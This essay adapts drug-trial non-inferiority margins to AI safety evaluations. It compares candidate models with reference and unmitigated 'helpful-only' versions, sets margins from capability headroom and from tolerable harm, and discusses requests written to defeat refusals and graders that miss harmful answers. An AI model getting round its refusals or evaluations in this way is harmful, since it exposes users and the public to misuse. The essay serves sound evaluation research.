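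The FDA's draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced its bounds with minimum amounts of patient exposure to the drug. Companies should have at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two years. The patients should include at least 600 with established cardiovascular disease and 500 with moderate to severe chronic kidney disease. If a specific concern arises before approval, a company may still have to collect enough events to exclude "a meaningful degree of risk".

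Requiring a minimum exposure implicitly sets a margin. Suppose the treated and control groups each have 4,000 patient-years and an event rate of 1% a year. With 40 events in each group, the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio would be about 1.55. At a rate of 0.5%, it would be about 1.86, which would have failed the old pre-approval test. The new approach is cheaper and covers a wider range of harms, but the increase in risk it tolerates varies with the event rate.

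Diabetes drugs of this period may have been safe anyway, or the prospect of a large trial may have discouraged companies from developing the more doubtful ones. The favourable results therefore do not prove that the bounds were unnecessary.

### Ruling out a doubling of serious asthma events

Long-acting beta-agonists are inhaled drugs that relax the muscles around the airways. In an earlier trial, 13 patients on one of these drugs, salmeterol, died from asthma, compared with 3 on placebo. Many of those patients were not taking inhaled steroids, which treat the underlying inflammation. The FDA therefore required manufacturers to test whether a beta-agonist combined with a steroid was more dangerous than the steroid alone.

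The outcome was a serious asthma-related event, meaning hospital admission, intubation (insertion of a breathing tube) or death. The trials in adults and adolescents had to rule out a hazard ratio of 2.0, which means a doubling of the rate at which these events occur over time. For children aged 4 to 11, the limit was 2.7. The manufacturers designed the trials with the FDA's guidance, but neither Stempel (2016), the report of GlaxoSmithKline's adult trial, nor the agency's review explains why a doubling was the right limit.

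Feasibility probably influenced the choice of margin. Stempel and colleagues expected 0.75% of patients on the steroid alone to have an event in 26 weeks. They calculated that 11,664 patients would produce 87 patients with events, enough for a 90% chance of passing at a margin of 2.0. By the same formula, a margin of 1.3 would have required roughly 81,000 patients. The looser limit for children also seems to have been chosen to keep the trial smaller, since it is hard to see why a larger relative increase would be more acceptable in children.

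FDA (2017) reports that every completed trial met its objective. The adult trials each had about 11,700 patients, and the children's trial had 6,208.

| Trial | Patients with a serious event, combination and steroid alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline, adults and adolescents | 34 and 33 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) | 2.0 |
| AstraZeneca, adults and adolescents | 43 and 40 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) | 2.0 |
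| Merck, adults and adolescents | 39 and 32 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) | 2.0 |
| GlaxoSmithKline, children | 27 and 21 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) | 2.7 |

The children's trial would have failed at the adult margin. The FDA pooled the three adult trials and found a ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.44. It removed its most prominent warning about asthma-related death from the combination products, but acknowledged that the trials were not designed to rule out any increase in risk.

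A larger problem is that the trials provided little information about the outcome that had prompted them. Busse (2018), a combined analysis by the trials' joint oversight committee, covers 36,010 patients, including those in a fourth trial that Novartis stopped early when it withdrew its drug from the US market. There were two asthma-related deaths, both on the combination, and three intubations. Of the 227 patients with a serious event, 226 had been admitted to hospital, so in practice the margin of 2.0 was a limit on admissions. Busse and colleagues acknowledge that results for admissions might hide an increase in deaths or intubations, and doubt that prospective trials can estimate the risk of those rarer events precisely. The trials also excluded patients with a history of life-threatening asthma.

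The choice of analysis also affected the result. Busse and colleagues found a relative risk of serious events of 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43) in their main analysis and 1.24 (0.94 to 1.65) in an analysis limited to patients who had received at least one dose. They call the two findings very similar. Both upper limits are below a margin of 2.0, but only the main analysis has an upper limit below 1.5. Anyone who sets a margin in advance therefore also needs to specify the analysis in advance.

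These limits are easier to accept because the combination had a measurable benefit. The proportion of patients with an asthma exacerbation, a worsening that required steroid treatment beyond the inhaler, fell from 11.7% to 9.8%, while the proportion with a serious event rose from 0.60% to 0.66%. The benefit matters when deciding whether to use the drug, but it would have been a poor reason to loosen the margin beforehand, because nobody yet knew how large it would be. For efficacy trials, the EMA's draft does not allow a company to justify a larger margin by assuming advantages it has yet to demonstrate.

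### PRECISION and the choice of comparator

Celecoxib is a painkiller for arthritis. Two drugs of the same type, rofecoxib and valdecoxib, left the market in 2004 and 2005 after safety problems, according to The Rheumatologist. The FDA let celecoxib stay on the market but required a cardiovascular safety trial, PRECISION, which compared it with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and naproxen, in patients at increased cardiovascular risk. The margin was a hazard ratio of about 1.33, much stricter than in the asthma trials.

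PRECISION followed 24,081 patients for an average of 34 months. The main outcome was a cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke. Patient Care Online reports that this occurred in 188 patients on celecoxib (2.3%), 201 on naproxen (2.5%) and 218 on ibuprofen (2.7%). These counts put the upper end of the 95% interval for celecoxib's relative risk at about 1.13 against naproxen and 1.04 against ibuprofen. Among patients still taking their assigned drug, the upper ends were 1.15 and 1.02, according to the figures in *Balancing the evidence*. All four values were well below the margin, which at naproxen's event rate would have allowed about 8 additional events per 1,000 patients over the 34 months.

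PRECISION's result applies only to the doses it tested, 100 to 200 mg twice a day, which Reed and Nissen (2019) describe as moderate in *NSAID choice*. The trial could not show whether 400 mg twice a day was safe. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* summarises an earlier analysis of placebo-controlled trials, in which the hazard ratio was 1.8 at 200 mg twice a day and 3.1 at 400 mg.

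PRECISION compared celecoxib with ibuprofen and naproxen, which belong to a class of drugs that can themselves increase cardiovascular risk, and it had no placebo group. Celecoxib could have raised the risk considerably above that of no treatment and passed anyway, as long as the older drugs raised it by a similar amount. The comparison is still the useful one for a patient who needs one of the three drugs, but it does not measure the risk they add over no treatment. A comparison between a candidate model and a reference model has the same limitation.

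### A looser margin before release and a tighter one afterwards

The diabetes rules set a limit of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 after it. Patients could get a useful drug sooner, while the company collected the additional events needed for the stricter test. Until that test was done, patients were taking a drug that might increase their risk by almost 80%. The looser margin is defensible only if the later test takes place and somebody acts on the result.

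The FDA required a trial with a control group, because ordinary reports of side effects do not show how many events would have happened without the drug. Companies could combine the trial's data with data from a similarly designed pre-approval trial. During development, an independent committee had to classify events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Counting events differently before and after approval would make the two margins hard to compare.

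Monitoring also has to last long enough for the harm to appear. In one placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib, heart attacks and strokes occurred at 1.92 times the placebo rate, but the difference became significant only after 18 months. Collecting the necessary number of events can take even longer. Collecting 611 events requires about 20,000 patient-years of observation at a rate of 30 events per 1,000 patients a year, and more than 120,000 at a rate of 5 per 1,000.

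A 2007 law let the FDA require the post-approval trial, but the guidance set no general deadline for it. Delay can undo much of the protection that a stricter margin is meant to provide. PRECISION's results did not appear until 2016, more than ten years after the withdrawals that prompted the trial, and celecoxib was on sale throughout.

An AI developer could adopt the same structure by releasing a candidate model to a limited group under a looser margin, then requiring a stricter test before wider release. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to keep the reference model in service, assign users or requests to the two models at random, and have reviewers classify harmful outputs without knowing which model produced them. This could work for frequent outcomes such as compliance with harmful requests. If the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, the developer cannot wait for enough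 of them to happen, so the stricter test would have to use a more common warning sign, which has the same weakness as using hospital admissions to judge the risk of asthma deaths. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model if it fails. That is possible if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but not once other people have downloaded its weights, the numerical values needed to run it. A model whose weights will be released should therefore meet the stricter margin first.

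## What can stand in for the control's effect when the subject is an AI model

The asthma and diabetes trials had no M1 because there was no benefit to preserve. AI propensity scores can reflect such a benefit, since developers reduce the rate of harmful answers by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by adding safeguards such as filters. This reduction resembles a control drug's effect over placebo, so an evaluator could measure it, take a cautious estimate as M1, and let a candidate model lose some fraction of it.

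Nobody appears to have published a margin of this kind for a dangerous-capability or propensity score, so the calculation has to be built from the clinical rules. It is least useful when safeguards work well.

### A preserved fraction in image generation

The only published preserved fraction for AI seems to concern image quality. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied image generators trained on their own ratings of the images they produce. During training, these ratings rose while independent measures of quality fell. Having a separate model judge every image corrects the problem but slows training, so they wanted to show that judging only 1 image in 16, or 1 in 32, works no worse.

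One study used training with a separate judge as the control and training without it as the placebo. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their descriptions, one generator scored 56.0% with the judge and 44.9% without it. The margin was half of this 11.1-point difference, or 5.55 points.

This is less cautious than the FDA's method, because Chen and Pan halved the estimated difference instead of the lower end of its confidence interval. They also required the margin to be at least twice the standard error of the original generator's score. This floor prevents an unreasonably strict margin when the control's effect is small, though it never affected the margin in their experiments. In a safety test it would be counterproductive, because a noisier evaluation could give the candidate a larger margin.

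The choice of placebo also made the margin larger. Training without the separate judge lowered the generator's score from the 49.5% it had before this training. Measured from that earlier score, the judge's effect is 6.5 points, and half of it is 3.25. On a second test, DPG-Bench, the margin allows a score of 76.75, just below the 76.9 the generator scored without any further training. Chen and Pan's main result still holds, because their complete method scored significantly higher than the full judge on both tests while judging only 1 picture in 16. An evaluator deriving a margin for a risk score would have to defend the choice of placebo more carefully.

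Other AI researchers have justified margins without estimating a control's effect. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) comes closest to a fraction rule. It uses a margin of 0.005 in AUROC, a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That margin is about one-tenth of the effect of target leakage, an error in which a model's inputs reveal the answer. The leakage effect provides a reference for the margin's size, but it is not a benefit that anyone wants to preserve.

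Two other papers borrow from medicine more directly. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), on an AI detector, compares its margin with the 8 percentage points tolerated in a trial of amoxicillin for childhood pneumonia. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) adopts a margin of 0.05 on the same accuracy scale, partly because studies of diagnostic tests use similar margins. Neither comparison establishes the consequences of a loss of that size in the new setting.

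### The 90% and 4% example

The natural placebo for a safeguard is the *unmitigated model*, a version of the model without refusal training or safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls it the pre-mitigation model and calls the protected version the post-mitigation model. The reference model's safety training and safeguards then correspond to the control drug.

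Suppose an evaluator sends 2,000 harmful requests to both versions of the reference model. The unmitigated version complies with 1,800 of them (90%) and the released version with 80 (4%). The safeguards' effect is 86 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 84.4 to 87.6, so M1 is the lower bound, 84.4 points.

If the evaluator follows the custom in cardiovascular trials and preserves half of M1, the margin is 42.2 points. A candidate that truly complied with 46% of harmful requests would then count as no worse than a reference that complies with 4%. With 2,000 requests per model, a candidate could pass with an observed compliance rate of almost 44%.

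A sensible evaluator would not accept a rule that treats 46% as equivalent to 4%. In a small case study in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests about chemistry, while three other models complied with fewer than 15%. They considered GPT-4o's combination of high compliance and extensive chemical knowledge a serious safety concern. Their requests differ from those in the invented example, but the rule would miss the kind of contrast they thought important.

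Changing the scale helps only partly. Three calculations that each "preserve half of the effect" would let the candidate comply with up to 17%, 19% or 38% of requests. The unmitigated version complies 22.5 times as often as the released one, and the lower end of the 95% interval for this ratio is about 18.1. The FDA's method for warfarin halves the logarithm of that lower bound, which is the same as taking its square root. This gives a ratio of about 4.3 and a limit of 17%. Starting from the estimate of 22.5 instead gives 19%. The FDA's method for tenecteplase, which halves the reduction in relative risk, gives 38%.

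The table gives the highest true compliance rate that the evaluator would tolerate in a candidate, using the cautious lower bounds.

| Share of the safeguards' effect preserved | Highest rate on the difference scale | Highest rate on the log-ratio scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the margin is M1) | 88.4% | 72.6% |
| 50% | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 90% | 12.4% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

A test against M1 itself would show only that the candidate complies less often than the reference's unmitigated version. That would catch a gross failure, such as a developer releasing the wrong version. It is a very low standard for a model that people expect to refuse nearly all harmful requests.

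Preserving 99% gives a margin of 0.84 points on the difference scale, which looks more reasonable, but clinical practice provides no reason to choose 99%. An evaluator who chose it because 0.84 points seemed tolerable would be judging the margin itself, since any margin can be restated as a fraction. A margin of 1 point preserves 98.8% of the effect and a margin of 2 points preserves 97.6%. These percentages look almost the same, although the second margin permits twice as much additional harm. The EMA's objection to using a fraction as a clinical justification therefore applies with particular force here, and the evaluator still has to explain what the additional harmful answers would lead to.

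A fraction rule also makes the tolerated harm depend on a model that nobody intends to release. Suppose a second reference model also complies with 4% of requests, but its unmitigated version complies with only 30%. M1 is then 23.8 points, and a rule that preserves half of it allows a candidate to comply with up to 15.9%. Users of the two reference models face the same rate of harmful answers, yet the evaluator would tolerate a rate almost three times as high if the candidate were compared with the first model instead of the second. The developer usually builds the unmitigated version, so it could obtain a larger margin by training that version to comply more often.

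HIV prevention poses a similar difficulty in medicine, because the existing drugs prevent most infections. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that a highly effective control makes non-inferiority trials challenging. It would be hard to test whether a new drug preserves more than the customary 50% of the control's effect. According to *Sample Size Calculation for Active-Arm Trial with Counterfactual Incidence* (2020), HIV prevention trials already have 3,000 to 5,000 participants and last two or three years, and future non-inferiority trials would have to be much larger and longer. That paper therefore explores comparing infections among participants taking a new drug with an estimate of how many would have occurred without any drug. AI evaluators have an easier option, since they can run the unmitigated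 model.

### Whether an unmitigated model is a fair placebo

A placebo lacks the active ingredient but otherwise resembles the drug as closely as possible. An unmitigated model should likewise lack the safety measures and match the released model in everything else. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model for several objectives at once, including refusal, so there may be no earlier version with everything except safety training. In that case, the developer has to make one for the evaluation.

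Further training can change a model whatever its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) addressed this problem in small code-writing models that repair their own errors. It compared learned repair instructions with placebos that kept the form of the instructions but removed or scrambled their content. The placebos did as well as the real instructions or slightly better, so there was no evidence that the content helped. The paper did not claim equivalence or non-inferiority, because no margin had been set. A strict placebo for safety training would similarly be the same amount of training on unrelated material.

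OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) takes a related precaution when comparing two methods of safety training. It uses a pair of models built with the same architecture and amount of safety training, and otherwise the same training data, so that only the method differs. It also compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two released models that differ in many other ways. The two comparisons gave similar results in general, but only the matched pair can isolate the effect of the training method. An evaluator estimating M1 needs a pair matched this closely, with safety training removed from one model.

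Existing helpful-only models often do not meet that standard. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests. Such refusals make the safeguards' effect look smaller than it is, so M1 is too small and the margin too strict.

A more dangerous fault is that removing a model's refusals may make it more harmful than it would have been without any safety training. The comparison would then count harm caused by the removal as harm the safeguards prevented, making M1 too large. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that some existing helpful-only models show emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one kind of bad behaviour has produced other kinds as well. Most of the helpful-only models tested also kept helping with harmful requests when explicitly told to refuse, although they could follow other instructions.

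Evaluators cannot avoid these problems by borrowing an effect measured on another model. *Beyond Creed* (2026) applied the same kind of light safety training to models from three families and measured how often each refused the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Refusals rose by 14.7 percentage points in one family and by 25.9 in another. A drug regulator would call this a failure of the constancy assumption, even though the models were of similar types and were trained on the same safety data.

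The candidate also has an unmitigated version of its own, whereas in a drug trial one placebo group serves for both drugs. Suppose a candidate's unmitigated version complies with 98% of harmful requests and its released version with 10%. Its safeguards have an effect of 88 points, slightly more than the reference's 86, but the released candidate complies two and a half times as often as the released reference. Now suppose a second candidate's unmitigated version complies with 40% and its released version with 4%. Its safeguards have less than half the effect of the reference's, but the two released models are equally safe on this score. Comparing the safeguards' effects would therefore favour the first candidate, even though it is less safe. The non-inferiority test should compare the released models' scores, and the developer can use each model's unmitigated version to find out how much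 of its score depends on safeguards.

### Running the three models together

The unmitigated model is probably most useful as a third arm in the new evaluation. In drug trials, the EMA considers it scientifically ideal to randomly assign patients to the new drug, the control or placebo, but often hard to justify ethically. An AI evaluation leaves no patient untreated, so the evaluator can give the same requests to all three models and have the same people or software grade the answers.

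The evaluator would follow the EMA's order and first check that the candidate complies less often than the unmitigated model, then test whether it is worse than the reference by the margin or more. The first check no longer relies on the constancy assumption, because the evaluator measures the safeguards' effect under the same conditions as the candidate. The margin in the second test still needs its own justification.

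The third arm also helps reveal a broken evaluation. Suppose that an unmitigated model, a reference and a candidate actually comply with 90%, 4% and 8% of 2,000 requests, but the grading software recognises only one harmful answer in ten. The recorded rates are then 9%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the difference between candidate and reference is about 0.9 points, so the candidate passes at a margin of 1 point. With accurate grading, the upper end would be about 5.5 points and the candidate would fail. An evaluator who ran only the reference and the candidate might accept the low scores, but one who also ran the unmitigated model would see from its 9% that something was wrong.

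Passing this check with the unmitigated model shows only that the evaluation can detect a very large difference. An evaluation that easily distinguishes 90% from 4% may still fail to distinguish 4% from 5%, for instance because it uses too few requests or its grader misses subtle cases.

Developers often compare only two released models. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card, OpenAI describes the model as "comparable" to its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, in all but two categories of disallowed content, meaning that the differences were not statistically significant. The exceptions, gore and disallowed sexual content, show that the test could detect a difference in those two categories, but not that it could in the others. A third arm would have provided some evidence about the others, but OpenAI would still have needed a margin to claim that the new model was no worse.

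The necessary data sometimes exist already. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) compares how often the model answers harmful requests with and without a refusal policy in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Grok 4 refused far more of the requests with the policy included. This is the kind of effect that M1 requires, but it is the effect of the policy alone, because removing the policy does not undo any refusal training. xAI reused the refusal evaluation for its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). If a developer keeps the same requests from one release to the next, it can run the old model, the new one and their less protected versions on the same test.

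Access is a greater obstacle. In early 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported results for both versions of a model, with OpenAI's o1 as a partial exception, and that outside evaluators mostly tested the released version. Practice has since improved in places. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several helpful-only versions from different points in training and on the version intended for release. Anthropic ran these tests to track how dangerous capabilities developed, not to calculate a margin. Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to have access to unmitigated models too, under strict security because anyone who stole one could use it without restrictions.

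### Headroom for capability scores

A capability score has no equivalent of M1. Evaluators try to measure what a model can do when it is not refusing, and refusal training is not supposed to change that. Even if safety training removed some dangerous knowledge, most of the score would reflect the model's general ability, and a more capable candidate would score higher than its reference.

The placebo could instead be having no model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer can estimate the risk of misuse if it does not deploy its AI assistant, if it deploys the assistant without safeguards, and if it deploys it with them. The developer then calculates how much risk the safeguarded assistant adds compared with not deploying it. This baseline is useful, but deploying the assistant normally increases the risk or leaves it unchanged. The margin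 therefore has to be an acceptable increase in risk, as in the safety trials of diabetes drugs.

The nearest counterpart to M1 for a capability score is *headroom*, the distance between the reference model's score and the score at which the developer would judge its risk differently. If the reference solves 30% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the developer has decided that a model solving 50% needs much stronger protection, the headroom is 20 points. A candidate that scores 20 points above the reference belongs in a different risk category, so the margin should never exceed 20 points, just as the margin for a drug should never exceed M1.

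The headroom should also allow for error in the reference's score, as M1 does for the control's effect. If the reference solved 60 of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its score extends up to about 36%. The cautious headroom is then a little under 14 points.

Unlike M1, headroom is an upper limit that depends on a threshold somebody has chosen. M1 comes from a control drug's measured effect, which a committee can't increase by changing a rule. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen et al.) tested four models on WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, and applied a threshold of 60% correct answers, which it described as arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, leaving 5 points of headroom, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, leaving 15. GPT-4o and o1 had none, with scores of 70% to 75%. Raising the threshold to 65% would have doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headroom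 without any change in the model.

Real thresholds usually describe capability levels in words, so a developer has to decide which test scores correspond to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having reached the company's "High" level in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Self-improvement is therefore the only one of these areas in which a successor could be more capable and still remain below "High". OpenAI relies on safeguards in the other two areas, so a comparison with GPT-5.6 would have to include scores for how well the safeguards work.

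If the margin equals the full headroom, the reference model is hardly necessary. The evaluator could test directly whether the upper end of the candidate's interval lies below 50%, avoiding the uncertainty in the reference's score. Comparison with a reference is more useful when the evaluator has replaced the old tasks with harder ones. The 50% threshold does not apply to the new tasks, but the evaluator can run the reference on them to see how its score has changed. The evaluator then has to recalculate the headroom for the new tasks.

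Developers will normally want a margin smaller than the headroom, but the headroom does not determine how much smaller. A margin of half the headroom would allow the candidate to solve 40% of the tasks. In a drug trial, losing half of the control's effect corresponds to a known number of additional deaths or failed treatments, but a rise from 30% to 40% of tasks solved does not correspond to a known amount of additional harm. The additional tasks might be routine exercises, or they might include the one step that had kept inexperienced attackers from succeeding.

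The fraction depends on how much the developer trusts the threshold, how well its tests bring out a model's full ability, how quickly it could introduce stronger safeguards if the next model crossed the threshold, and how many later releases will use the same headroom. Depending on these factors, a developer could reasonably set the margin at a quarter of the headroom or at three quarters. The fraction is a policy choice, and calling the resulting margin M2 would make it look more like a measurement than it is.

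One advantage of using headroom rather than a fraction of the safeguards' effect is that the margin becomes stricter as the danger grows. If the reference scores 48%, half of the headroom is 1 point. A fraction of the safeguards' effect, measured on the difference scale, gives a larger margin when the unmitigated model is more dangerous.

### How the margin depends on what the evaluator measures

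An *estimand* is an exact definition of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. It specifies the patients, the treatments, the outcome, and how to count patients whose treatment does not go as planned. *Estimands and the Choice of Non-Inferiority Margin under ICH E9(R1)* (Mütze, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) shows that M1 can change with the estimand even when the drug and the trials stay the same.

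A pooled analysis covered eight placebo-controlled trials of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. Some patients had stopped taking it or had used other obesity treatments. When every patient's weight change was counted regardless of this, the drug reduced body weight by 10.9 percentage points more than placebo, and M1 was 8.85 points. The trials had also estimated the effect if nobody had stopped and no other treatments had been available. By that definition, the effect was 12.6 points and M1 was 10.3.

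Mütze and colleagues then imagined a new trial that counts patients who stop treatment but estimates what would have happened if patients had not taken other treatments. None of the past trials had used this mixed definition. The team expected the effect under it to lie between the two results and suggested using the smaller M1, 8.85, as a practical choice but not a general rule.

A refusal during a capability test raises the same problem. To measure what the released model does, an evaluator should count a refused task as a failure. To measure what the model could do without its refusals, the evaluator should use an unmitigated version or find another way to get an answer. The same reference model might score 12% the first way and 30% the second. With a threshold of 50%, its headroom would be 38 points or 20 points. If the threshold refers to what a model can do, only the 20-point figure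 is meaningful.

For propensity scores, the estimand includes which safeguards are switched on and how hard users try to get around them. The next table extends the invented example to four conditions, each tested with 2,000 requests per model. The unmitigated model complies with 90% of requests in every condition.

| What the evaluator measures | Reference complies with | M1 | Highest candidate rate, preserving 50% | Highest candidate rate, preserving 99% |
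|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, plain requests | 4% | 84.4 points | 46.2% | 4.8% |
| Model with a filter, plain requests | 1% | 87.6 points | 44.8% | 1.9% |
| Model alone, requests written to defeat refusals | 30% | 57.6 points | 58.8% | 30.6% |
| Model after users have removed its refusal training | 89% | None | None | None |

In the last condition, the difference from the unmitigated model is 1 point, and its 95% interval includes zero. The mitigation therefore has no demonstrated effect to preserve, as with aspirin in the heart attack trials. This condition matters for models whose weights the developer publishes, since users can retrain them. A margin derived from plain requests would give false reassurance about such a release.

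Even preserving 99% allows the compliance rate to almost double when the filter is on, but to rise by only about a fiftieth when users try to defeat the refusals. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* (2019) proposes a way to avoid this kind of inconsistency by replacing the single margin with a curve, the *non-inferiority frontier*, that gives the highest acceptable event rate in the new group for every possible rate in the control group. In medicine, researchers use the curve in case the control rate differs from what they expected. An AI evaluator can measure the reference's rate beforehand, but could still use a curve to set consistent limits for several conditions, such as 1.2% where the reference complies with 1%, 4.8% where it complies with 4%, and 31% where it complies with 30%. The points on the curve still need a justification based on harm.

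Both models must be tested under the same condition, unless the evaluator wants to compare complete products. If only the candidate has a filter, it may pass because the filter works, even though the model behind it has become much more likely to comply with harmful requests. This is acceptable if users can reach the model only through the filter, but not if the developer plans to offer the model without it or attackers are likely to get past it.

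A developer therefore needs at least two comparisons before a release. The first compares the unmitigated versions of the candidate and the reference on capability, with a margin inside the headroom. The second compares the released versions on propensity, under both plain requests and serious attempts to defeat the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues also argue for testing both versions. A model with dangerous capabilities and strong refusals may be suitable for release through a controlled service, but they consider publishing its weights clearly unsafe, however low its compliance rate.

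## Deriving the margin from a tolerable increase in harm

An evaluator can start with an increase in real harm that people would tolerate and work backwards to a difference in a risk score. This ties the margin to the additional harm it permits, which an evaluator can't learn from the effect of a model's safeguards or from its headroom. For a propensity score, the simplest version of this calculation takes one line.

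### The formula and an invented example

Suppose that people make *N* harmful requests to a model each year, and that each harmful answer has a probability *q* of leading to a harmful event that would not otherwise have happened. If the candidate's compliance rate exceeds the reference's by *d*, the candidate gives *N* × *d* additional harmful answers a year, which lead on average to *N* × *d* × *q* additional events. Let *H* be the largest number of additional events a year that somebody is prepared to tolerate. The margin is the value of *d* that produces exactly *H* events:

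δ = *H* / (*N* × *q*).

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose *H* is 0.5, or one additional event every two years, *N* is 1,000,000, and *q* is 1 in 10,000. Then *N* × *q* is 100 and δ is 0.5/100 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. A reference that complies with 4% of harmful requests leads to 4 events a year, and a candidate that complies with 4.5% leads to 4.5.

The input that evaluators know least about is probably *q*. The table changes it tenfold in each direction and leaves *H* and *N* alone.

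| Chance that a harmful answer leads to harm (invented) | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 points |

The smallest of these margins is an eightieth of the reference's 4% rate, and the largest would let that rate more than double.

An evaluator who considers all three values of *q* equally likely should derive the margin from the average of *q*, because the expected number of events depends on that average. It is about 3.7 in 10,000, which gives a margin of 0.135 points. Averaging the three margins would give 1.85 points, and the expected increase would then be almost 7 events a year instead of 0.5. The highest value of *q* should influence the margin most because it contributes most of the expected harm.

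Evaluators can also use the formula in reverse to check a proposed margin. With the same *H* and *N*, a margin of 2 points is acceptable only if *q* is no higher than 1 in 40,000. Critics may not know *q*, but they can ask the developer why it should be that low.

The margin also depends on how many people use the model. A limited release that receives 100,000 harmful requests a year would allow a margin of 5 points instead of 0.5, so the developer has to recalculate the margin before releasing the model more widely.

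### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*H* is an example of a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a risk threshold might allow the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage to rise by at most a stated number of percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts risk thresholds with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer needs additional safety measures. Headroom is the distance to a capability threshold.

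Capability thresholds are the more common of the two in developers' safety policies, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Numerical statements of tolerable risk are less common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies, and it scored one developer 10% on whether it states its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers and 0% on whether it states it fully as a severity and a probability.

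Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle because they concern harm itself and can use the same units for different dangers. A developer that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may tolerate far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. But there is little data from past incidents for estimating risk, and a company has an incentive to produce low estimates if a high one would delay a release. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

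In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical of numerical risk thresholds. They outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it has to show that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They chose this qualitative wording because nobody can currently evaluate a quantitative risk threshold reliably. They think connecting test results to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the methods do not have.

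This is a good reason to distrust a margin of 0.135 points, but it does not provide another way to choose one, and a non-inferiority test needs a margin. An evaluator who declines to estimate *q* and picks 2 points has still accepted some number of additional events, without knowing how many. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide implicitly how much harm is acceptable whenever they release a model.

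Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give another reply in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They accept that their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "moderate risk" does not. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that researchers can check such estimates against events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and recorded damage hardly changes, the risk model needs revision. This check works for common crimes such as fraud, but only after the AI model is in use, and it helps little with a catastrophe that has never happened.

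Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present, and the same caution should apply to the formula. It is best used for now to rule out margins that would be acceptable only with implausible inputs.

Whoever chooses *H* also has to say which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once limited the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million, and later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an *H* of 0.5 is a combined limit for five types of misuse, each with its own risk score, an equal split leaves 0.1 events for each. With *N* and *q* as before, each margin is 0.1 points.

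If *H* is copied from another industry, its size depends on which industry and country it comes from. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the tolerated probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Because δ is proportional to *H*, this choice could change the margin by a factor of 100,000.

### From a test score to real-world success

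A risk score is a *surrogate*, a measurement that stands in for an outcome too rare, slow or dangerous to measure directly. In the asthma trials, hospital admissions were the surrogate for deaths. For a surrogate to support a margin, a change in the score has to predict a change in the harm, which requires more than dangerous models generally scoring higher than harmless ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that capability scores often miss factors such as how attackers behave and where a model is used.

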